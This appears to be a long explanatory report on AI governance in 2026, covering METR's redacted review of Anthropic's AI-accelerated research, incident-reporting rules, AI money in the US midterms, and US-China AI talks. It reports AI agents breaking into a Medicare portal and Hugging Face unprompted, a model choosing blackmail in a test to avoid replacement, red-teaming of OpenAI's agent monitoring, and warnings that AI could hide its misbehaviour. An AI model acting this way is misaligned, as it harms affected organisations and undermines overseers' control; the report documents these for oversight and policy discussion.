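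The missing evidence also matters for one of Anthropic's safety commitments. Its scaling policy sets a threshold at AI that can compress two years of progress into one. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, but after reading the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that they appeared to have crossed it already. The comparison isn't exact, because the policy measures progress against the rate of 2018–2024 and METR used a later period. Still, an outsider who wants to know whether Anthropic should now be under its stricter rules has to decide which of the two to believe without seeing the evidence that both have seen.

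### Models that the public cannot use

METR's figures also depend on models that only Anthropic can use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models could still claim that progress has not sped up, apart from one jump, but that this claim fails once the internal models are included. The newest models changed the estimate only modestly, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had already published to METR's 1.9, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8.

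Companies hold models back for different reasons. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits, while Anthropic told the public about Model 2 and said it had no plans to release the model. Keeping a dangerous model from customers makes it harder for criminals to misuse the model. It does less to prevent accidents inside the company, since the model that broke into Medicare was also unreleased.

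Restricted release makes agreement harder. Many sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project wanted real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and by 2026 such behaviour was occurring in models they could not test. A programmer who tries the public version of Claude and finds it unreliable learns little about Model 4. But he also has good reason to doubt a company's claims about a secret model, because those claims also serve as advertising.

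### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", and so increase the danger METR was worried about. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

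The argument about danger is serious. If Anthropic has found a way to double its pace, publishing the method could help every competent rival do the same, including some with weaker safeguards. But the same redactions can serve both safety and commercial interests, so an outsider looking at a blacked-out paragraph can't tell whether Anthropic withheld it for safety, for commercial advantage, or only because it was embarrassing.

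Suppose that METR's staff and two members of the public all start with a 20% belief that AI is greatly speeding up AI research. The staff see internal evidence that is 20 times as likely if this is true as if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises their belief to 83%. The other two can't see that evidence, only METR's conclusion, so they will end up disagreeing about AI if they differ on how reliable METR is. The first thinks METR would reach this conclusion 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false, perhaps because Anthropic chose what to show. That is a ratio of 3, so her belief rises to 43%. The second accepts the 90% figure but thinks METR would reach the conclusion only 5% of the time if it were false. His ratio is 18, so his belief rises to 82%.

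Stronger evidence inside Anthropic would help the first reader only if it also made METR less likely to be misled. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before the investigation. That is useful to her because reviewers are more persuasive when they change their minds than when they find what they expected, although she still has to take their word for what changed their minds.

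Some secrets also need to be kept longer than others. Details of a flaw in a website are dangerous until someone repairs it, which might take days. A faster training method could be useful to a rival for months or longer. A company could therefore agree to publish some redacted passages after a fixed delay, so that outsiders can check whether the reviewers were right. The reviewers would also know from the start that their judgements could be checked.

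### Who would see what

The main proposals for reducing this dependence on companies differ in whom they inform.

| Remedy | Who learns something | What they learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Victims and regulators, sometimes the public | What went wrong, if the company noticed it | A company that doesn't look has nothing to report |
| Protected whistleblowing | Whoever the law lets an employee tell | What an employee knows and considers wrong | Somebody must risk a career |
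| Embedded evaluators | A few outside researchers, then readers of their conclusions | Internal data, unreleased models, staff opinions | The company chooses them and can redact |
| Confidential government access | Selected officials | Dangerous details unsuitable for publication | Voters have to trust the officials |
| Audits | The auditor, then a regulator or the public | Whether the company followed a set of rules | The rules may be weak |

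A duty to report incidents would have helped most directly in the Medicare case, if it had covered that case. OpenAI had only its own voluntary standard. In September it was promising to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome it because the law would set clear expectations.

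California already has such a duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. It includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it probably would not have counted even if the portal had been in California. The state keeps the reports confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027.

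The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the breach to tell Services Australia.

All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, and finding incidents is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 specialised chips. A less careful developer could skip the search, save the money and still comply with the rules. Reporting rules therefore work much better if they also require developers to monitor their agents, and if somebody tests the monitoring. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's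 internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, according to a summary METR published in October. METR has also warned that AI systems could start hiding evidence of their own misbehaviour.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has noticed and chosen not to report. California's act protects employees who assess critical safety risks when they tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the Medicare case, an employee who knew about the breach on 12 August might have shortened the wait by reporting it. But a whistleblower can't report a breach that nobody has found, and someone who sees only part of the evidence may misjudge it when it is ambiguous. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would let an employee raise a worry without deciding alone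 whether it justifies breaking confidence.

Embedded evaluators see far more than a regulator would from reading incident reports. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted content. This arrangement is separate from the November investigation.

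Most outside reviewers get less access than METR does. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and reviewers in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that month that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Companies also decide whom to invite, so even an evaluator with complete freedom to publish has a reason to avoid offending the company if it wants to be invited back.

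Earlier reviews had even looser terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could silently leave the pilot any time before approving the use of their non-public information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. Readers could not tell whether a company had taken part and then left because it disliked where the findings were heading. METR still considered this a meaningful improvement on previous arrangements, in which companies had to approve certain reports. By November, METR could at least tell readers that important evidence was missing.

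Giving more people access also creates more places from which secrets can leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. A small non-profit that holds the training secrets of several AI companies is still an attractive target, and companies will cite this as a reason to keep access narrow.

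Governments can protect secrets better than most non-profits, and some can compel a company to answer. Giving them confidential access would suit details of unrepaired flaws, methods of making weapons and perhaps the reasons for Anthropic's speed-up. It could also let states share information, as the United States and China plan to do through their new incident channel. But the Australian documents suggest that informing officials is no substitute for informing the public. One of the government's first instincts was to control when people would find out, and its own safety institute had to wait for the news.

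Audits check only whether a company did what it promised or what the law requires. An auditor could check, for instance, whether OpenAI notified every victim by its own deadline, but not whether Anthropic's research was speeding up dangerously, because no accepted standard exists for judging that. Audits also need a promise definite enough to test, and companies have been moving away from such promises.

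### When disclosure stops attracting attention

Important facts can be disclosed and still go unnoticed. Anthropic published a long risk report on 14 August, and most coverage led with the company raising its rating of the risk from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that reporters missed the most serious part. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. These filters are among the stricter safeguards that Anthropic cites as proof that it keeps its promises. Anthropic had disclosed the gap, much as OpenAI had notified Australia on 10 September, but in both cases the people who needed the information did not notice it right away.

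Openness can also hurt the company that practises it. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page safety report on Claude Opus 4, which included a test in a fictional scenario where the model frequently chose blackmail to avoid being replaced. Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* describes the backlash and the risk that other companies would respond by disclosing less. Some companies were already reticent before then, as OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a comparable report and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. But if the most open company gets the worst headlines, its rivals will have another reason to disclose less.

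Raw incident counts are hard to interpret. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. A reader could conclude that its models are unusually dangerous, that it searched unusually hard, or that most of the incidents were trivial. As such announcements accumulate, many people will stop trying to work out which explanation is right. If regulators required companies to report both how many incidents they found and how many agent runs they searched, readers could at least compare rates.

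A common scale of severity would also help. Nuclear regulators grade events from 0 to 7, so a reporter who knows nothing about reactors can tell a faulty gauge from Chernobyl. An AI scale would need separate grades for the damage an incident does and for what it reveals about the model. The Medicare breach would rank near the bottom for damage, as Services Australia thought, but much higher for what it revealed. With that second grade, someone at the agency might have called the AI Safety Institute on the first day.

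## Voters, campaign money and the US midterm elections of 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected a new Congress after months of bad news about AI. Two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good. Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against data centres, won control of Congress. But voters cared more about other issues, and many opponents of data centres worried about water, noise or electricity bills rather than losing control of AI. The election made AI harder for politicians to ignore but did not produce agreement on what a law should contain.

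### Two networks with opposite aims

Much of the campaign money for AI came through super PACs, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single set of federal rules that would override state laws (pre-emption). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors.

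Public First, which wants stricter oversight, launched some months later to counter it. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that none of the money went to elections. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free up other donors' money for campaigning.

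Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. NDTV Profit notes that both networks promote AI and get most of their money from the tech industry, so their fight was partly between companies with different commercial interests. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger rules.

By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed (59%) won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates (at least 85%) won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published the figures.

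### Why the win rates mislead

A network can raise its win rate by backing people who would have won anyway. If it supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance, it should expect 42 victories even if its money changes nothing. Leading the Future's record was about the same. Stan reports that the network spent roughly $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge's analysis of federal records found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

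The writer Molly White, who tracks political spending by the technology industry, makes the same objection in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). She finds that super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency and AI industries won where their candidates were certain to win, but in competitive races they spent most of their money on candidates who lost. In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), published the morning after the vote, White counted twelve competitive races that had been decided. The industries had spent $74.7 million on the nine that their side lost.

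That total reflects cryptocurrency spending much more than AI spending. More than $64 million of it went to the Ohio race, where the crypto industry failed to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. AI groups spent only about $6 million in the lost Senate races on White's list, about two-thirds of it in South Carolina.

Donors' success can also look different when measured in seats rather than dollars. White's *Election results*, a snapshot of her tracker from election night, covers crypto and AI money in the primaries for 88 seats. The donors got the result they wanted in 80 of them, but 28% of the money went to the losing side.

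The published totals are hard to compare because they cover different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Over $63 million | Public First's midterm spending, by its own count |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's midterm spending |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs, on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $50.7 million | The two networks, on primaries only |
| $250 million | Crypto and AI super PACs together |

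The first two amounts add up to at least $117 million, more than the $79 million that White's tracker found for all AI super PACs. The networks' own totals probably include spending outside congressional races. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida. But that spending is a small part of the $38 million gap, and most of the rest is unexplained.

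Donors who spend money in safe seats may still get a hearing from the winner, and a few friendly legislators can help to delay or weaken a bill. But donors can't count on the candidates they back to support their positions. Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids".

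### Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In June he came second in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's count from federal records gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million for the two networks.

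Leading the Future could now say that it had helped defeat Bores, the author of a prominent AI law. But his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, so the race is poor evidence that the side with more money wins. It is also poor evidence that voters rejected AI safety, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on it too.

The campaign may have been aimed as much at other politicians as at Bores. A state legislator considering an AI bill has to wonder whether it will bring several million dollars of hostile advertising. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. It is hard to measure whether that worked, because there is no record of the bills that legislators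 were too nervous to introduce.

The victory also created problems for the winners. NDTV Profit reports that it mobilised advocates of AI safety, and that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Still, Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left, and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group plans to spend again in 2028.

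### Darline Graham in South Carolina

Trump handpicked the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate race in South Carolina, a state he had won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote, and Andrews will be the state's first Democratic senator in more than two decades.

Estimates of the AI money behind Graham range from over $2 million to $4.8 million. The lowest figure covers only American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future. The highest also includes Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network. White and NDTV Profit both give about $4.1 million, perhaps because the filings they used did not yet include the last payments.

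Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Graham's defeat is weak evidence for this. Building the Future joined the race in its final weeks, when the seat already looked vulnerable, so Graham's weakness attracted the money rather than resulting from it. Andrews had also campaigned on protecting children online and on phone-free schools. And Democrats won a Senate seat in Kansas, another strongly Republican state, where AI groups had spent only $81,000.

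### What voters told pollsters

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI "will harm society more than it will help", NDTV Profit reports. That is higher than the 57% of adults who called AI bad for society in October, but the questions and respondents were different.

The other widely quoted figure, as the Daily Caller News Foundation describes it, is that 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) seems to describe the same question but refers only to "AI data centers". A voter who was angry about a local data centre could have given either answer without having any view on AI itself.

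Voters could also call more than one issue a major factor. CBS News (2026) found that roughly nine in ten did so for government corruption, and about as many for the cost of living. By comparison, 56% is respectable for a new issue but far below the highest figures.

AI ranks much lower when people have to choose their most important issue. Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), a national survey of voters, found that 1% put AI first and another 3% put it second, while 29% put the cost of living first and 17% put it second. The main exit-poll question on priorities can't show whether AI had climbed by November. NBC offered six choices for the country's most important problem, and AI was not among them, according to *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. The economy came first with 39%, followed by the state of democracy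 with 33%.

In January, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance, but found that it had gained more than any other issue over the previous year. Americans were closer to agreeing that AI is harmful than to agreeing that it should be a priority.

### Why people oppose data centres

The clearest votes on AI were about data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting the construction of data centres or related equipment. The measures included a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban in Ohio.

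These results are better evidence of what people want than any candidate's victory is, because the measures were about one subject. The measures also had support across party lines. In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their own communities, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans.

The researchers also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. The most common reason was environmental damage, mentioned by 28%, while 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise, and 10% mentioned higher utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, and some of them may not have been thinking about loss of control. One of them wanted AI to be "proven safe" before any massive deployment, which could refer to almost any of AI's dangers.

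Concern about AI's effects on the environment has also grown quickly. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about these effects, up from 41% a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

Candidates turned these local grievances into a broader complaint about powerful companies. In Pennsylvania, where voters were already worried about living costs and jobs, the Democrat Paige Cognetti ran an advertisement about companies that had "taken what they wanted and left us with their mess to clean up". Garekar (2026), in *An unexpected tech issue is driving voter anger in US battleground states*, describes it as a reference to a painful period in the state's history. Cognetti won her race. The advertisement's appeal did not depend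 on whether AI could escape human control.

Fear of losing control of AI divides voters differently. In a Fox News poll that ended on 2 March, 52% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The share was higher among Republicans (58%) and very conservative voters (63%). In October, by contrast, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of human extinction.

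The wording may explain the reversal, since a conservative who distrusts powerful institutions might fear a takeover without expecting anyone to die. Republicans may also have followed their president, who called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. The October poll found an even wider split over economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans considered a high risk from AI's growth. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk of job losses.

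### Does a coalition of different worries count as agreement?

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre outside a small town, and three residents campaign to stop it for different reasons. The first fears for the water supply, the second for her electricity bill, and the third thinks the centre will train a system nobody can control. The company then offers to recycle its cooling water and build its own power station. This satisfies the first two residents, who stop campaigning and leave the third alone with his worry.

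These people support the same policy without sharing the same beliefs, which is useful up to a point. Legislators need votes, and voters can have different reasons for giving them. A temporary ban on construction also gives officials time to think, whatever people's reasons for supporting it. But an opponent can break up such a coalition by meeting its easiest demands, and the people most worried about losing control of AI would probably be the last to get anything.

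The policy may also be a poor way to address their worry. Restrictions on data centres could slow frontier AI development if enough places adopted them, because training needs a lot of computing power. If only some places did, companies could build elsewhere, and a ban in Ohio doesn't require anyone to test a model in Texas. Restrictions could even make people less safe if the work moved to a country with weaker rules, although Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas.

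The different worries seem to be connected. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre in their community, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. Someone who first hears about AI because of a local water dispute may later pay attention to its other dangers. It could also be that people who already dislike AI then find reasons to dislike a data centre.

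Some politicians are trying to make that connection for them. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a Democrat who won decisively, attacked tech titans who "build bunkers" while warning that their creation could cause human extinction. His audience could agree with this either as a warning about extinction or as a complaint about billionaires.

### The national swing to the Democrats

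Democrats had good prospects in 2026 even without AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. CBS News' early exit polls put Trump's approval rating at 38%, on course to be the lowest for any president at a midterm. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about four in ten of the roughly 80,000 voters interviewed for the AP Voter Poll said they wanted their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump.

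The results for candidates the super PACs supported also suggest a national swing. Most Republicans in close races lost, whether the light-regulation side or the safety side backed them, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. In Alabama, Public First spent $960,000 to help Republican Rhett Marques win his primary, but he lost to the Democrat in a district redrawn to favour Republicans. If views on AI had decided these races, candidates backed by the two networks should have fared differently.

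Miller and colleagues list several Democrats who won after campaigning against data centres, including Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, the new governor of Texas. But Democrats were winning almost everywhere, so nearly any theme they shared would look like a winning one. A more informative test would compare places with a planned data centre to similar places without one, to see whether the Republican vote fell further where a data centre was planned.

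The survey in Talking Points Memo offers some evidence that AI mattered. People who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. Some may have chosen a Democrat because of data centres, but others may have liked the Democrat first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centres. One survey can't distinguish the two. CBS News found that Republicans who opposed a local data centre still voted predominantly Republican.

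Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, lost his seat to Angela Gonzalez-Torres after Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 to support her. The national swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat, though purely local reasons might.

AI therefore probably helped Democrats somewhat, in an election they would have won without it. Politicians may act as though it mattered more than that. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. An election result can also become common knowledge among politicians. If they come to believe that defending AI companies loses votes, they will behave differently even if the belief is exaggerated.

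### Pre-emption

The networks disagree mainly about who should write AI rules. Leading the Future wants Congress to replace state AI laws with one national system, while its opponents want states to keep the right to set their own safeguards.

There is a reasonable case for national rules. California and New York have set different deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer can meet both by keeping to the shorter one, but it couldn't comply if two states' requirements were incompatible. Also, even if California regulates its developers well, Californians are still exposed to dangerous models built in a state that doesn't regulate its own.

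The objection to a federal law that overrides state laws is that most AI regulation in the United States is state law. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. A ceiling with strict rules might protect people better than a collection of state laws. One with weak rules would replace the protections in California and New York with much weaker ones, and Congress might take years to correct the mistake. People who want strong regulation can therefore support a national law in principle but oppose the one proposed.

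The dispute had also become partisan before the election. In December 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress polled people about a bill to prevent states from regulating AI. It told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans in Congress were the main people proposing the bill (*Preemption polling toplines*, 2025), so their answers probably reflected their opinion of Trump as well as of state powers. When Fox News asked voters that month who should oversee AI, without naming a bill, state governments and Congress got almost equal support.

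### What the incoming Congress has proposed

The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so its members can only announce their plans. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, said the Democratic majority must make it a top priority to protect jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires". Representative Valerie Foushee, whom Public First supported in a close primary, promised to regulate chatbots and to demand federal transparency and technical standards for generative AI. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who led the work on two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, will join them in the House.

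Some Republicans also want legislation. Celeste Maloy of Utah, another candidate Public First backed, has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. She will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets. Her bill and Senator Hawley's liability plan suggest that measures on specific dangers may attract support from both parties more easily than a general AI law.

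Any general law would need that support, because a minority in the Senate can block most bills that have fewer than 60 votes, and the president can veto a bill that passes. After the election, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed to the 60-vote requirement and urged supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition. His advice is sound, but the requirement also helps his side. If Congress does nothing, Leading the Future won't get pre-emption, but the industry won't face new federal rules.

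Investigations are easier to start than legislation is to pass, because a committee can demand a company's records without 60 votes in the Senate or the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, said technology executives would "need to plant new forests" to supply the paper for his party's subpoenas. The new majority may be able to learn more about what happens inside AI companies well before it can agree on how to regulate them.

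## The US-China talks and the argument from national security

A serious objection to an American law slowing frontier AI is that it would leave Chinese developers free to continue. In 2026 the two governments began to discuss the dangers of AI directly. By late November, American officials said that both sides had agreed to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither had agreed to develop AI more slowly. The two governments agree, at least in words, that AI must stay under human control, but each has given other aims a higher priority.

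### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed the subject in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a report about trade, despite its title, and has only one sentence on AI, at the end.

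When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards for AI and Trump resisted limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In a fact sheet the next day, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's name for AI, so the dialogue is not limited to systems that surpass people. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term.

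The channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese electricity network without being told to, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might think that Washington had ordered an attack. A quick and credible explanation would help, and both governments could want one even if neither believed that AI might cause human extinction.

But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody has made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that count as threats to national security. The Medicare breach might not have met that standard, since the agency responsible rated its impact "low", and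 no government could have reported it in the weeks before OpenAI found it.

Bessent described the purpose of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but said that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

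Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Global Times' report on the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), quotes no military commitment. It says Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The state-backed newspaper still calls the technology artificial intelligence.

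Trump's statements that week were mixed. VOA reports that at the summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he called almost completely good. Afterwards he told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". At the White House he spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). These positions are compatible if the guardrails are light and involve only the two countries. They also suggest that Trump sees some danger but would limit how much economic value he gives up to reduce it.

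### What each government has accepted and refused

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | A dialogue, an incident channel and, by Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions | A dialogue, coordination on safety risks and, by American accounts, the incident channel and the military understanding |
| Refused | Global governance of AI, and rules that would hold back American companies | Calls for a slowdown, and outside limits on its AI development |
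| Stated purpose of the dialogue | To manage shared risks and avoid misunderstandings while competing | To prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, as part of stable relations |

After the September summit, the White House's Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports. In June, Bessent had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

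China responded on 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo did not say that AI was safe or rule out China slowing down. But the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* describes a government that regulates AI strictly at home and is unwilling to accept limits from outside.

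The two governments also disagree about where to negotiate. Washington prefers talks between the two countries, while Beijing wants wider institutions. About a week after the Shenzhen meeting, Beijing issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting international rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report on the agreement, quotes a Shanghai professor who called the statement a very positive signal. Beijing may sincerely want broad rules, and it may also like a forum in which the United States has no special status.

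Trump and Xi were expected to meet for a fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would give them a chance to put more in writing.

### Humans in military decisions

Bessent announced the military understanding in a television interview on 20 November. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the understanding.

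Bessent's two phrases describe different rules. A ship's defences might shoot down an incoming missile automatically because no sailor could react in time. That would break a rule about "any" military decision but probably not a rule about "major" actions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

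It is also unclear how much a person would have to do. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Volný, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Even individual approval can be a formality if an officer has three minutes to approve 60 targets chosen by a machine, which leaves three seconds for each.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. He thinks the pressure to act quickly could lead commanders to rely on whatever the AI recommends unless there are clear limits. He expects deadly mistakes to continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", but would rather governments work out beforehand how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

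The United States is also expanding its use of military AI. Frudd reports that in September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two bills by Senator Mark Kelly that would protect human judgement in military decisions have not passed.

The understanding still has some value, because a shared norm can give officers on both sides a reason to object to a dangerous system, even if no inspector enforces it. As Bessent describes it, the understanding also covers many more operations than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But an oral agreement that only one side has described creates very little common knowledge. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that at the same summit, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir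 Putin, issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Trump and Xi could have issued a joint declaration on AI too, but did not.

A rule about military decisions would also not address most of the danger of losing control of AI. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no military task.

### Why a worried government might speed up

The security argument starts from the possibility that advanced AI will determine which countries are powerful. A state with much better AI could find weaknesses in its rival's computer networks, defend its own, design weapons faster and read more of the intelligence it collects. If AI also made its economy grow faster, it could pay for a larger military. And if AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow until the rival could no longer catch up.

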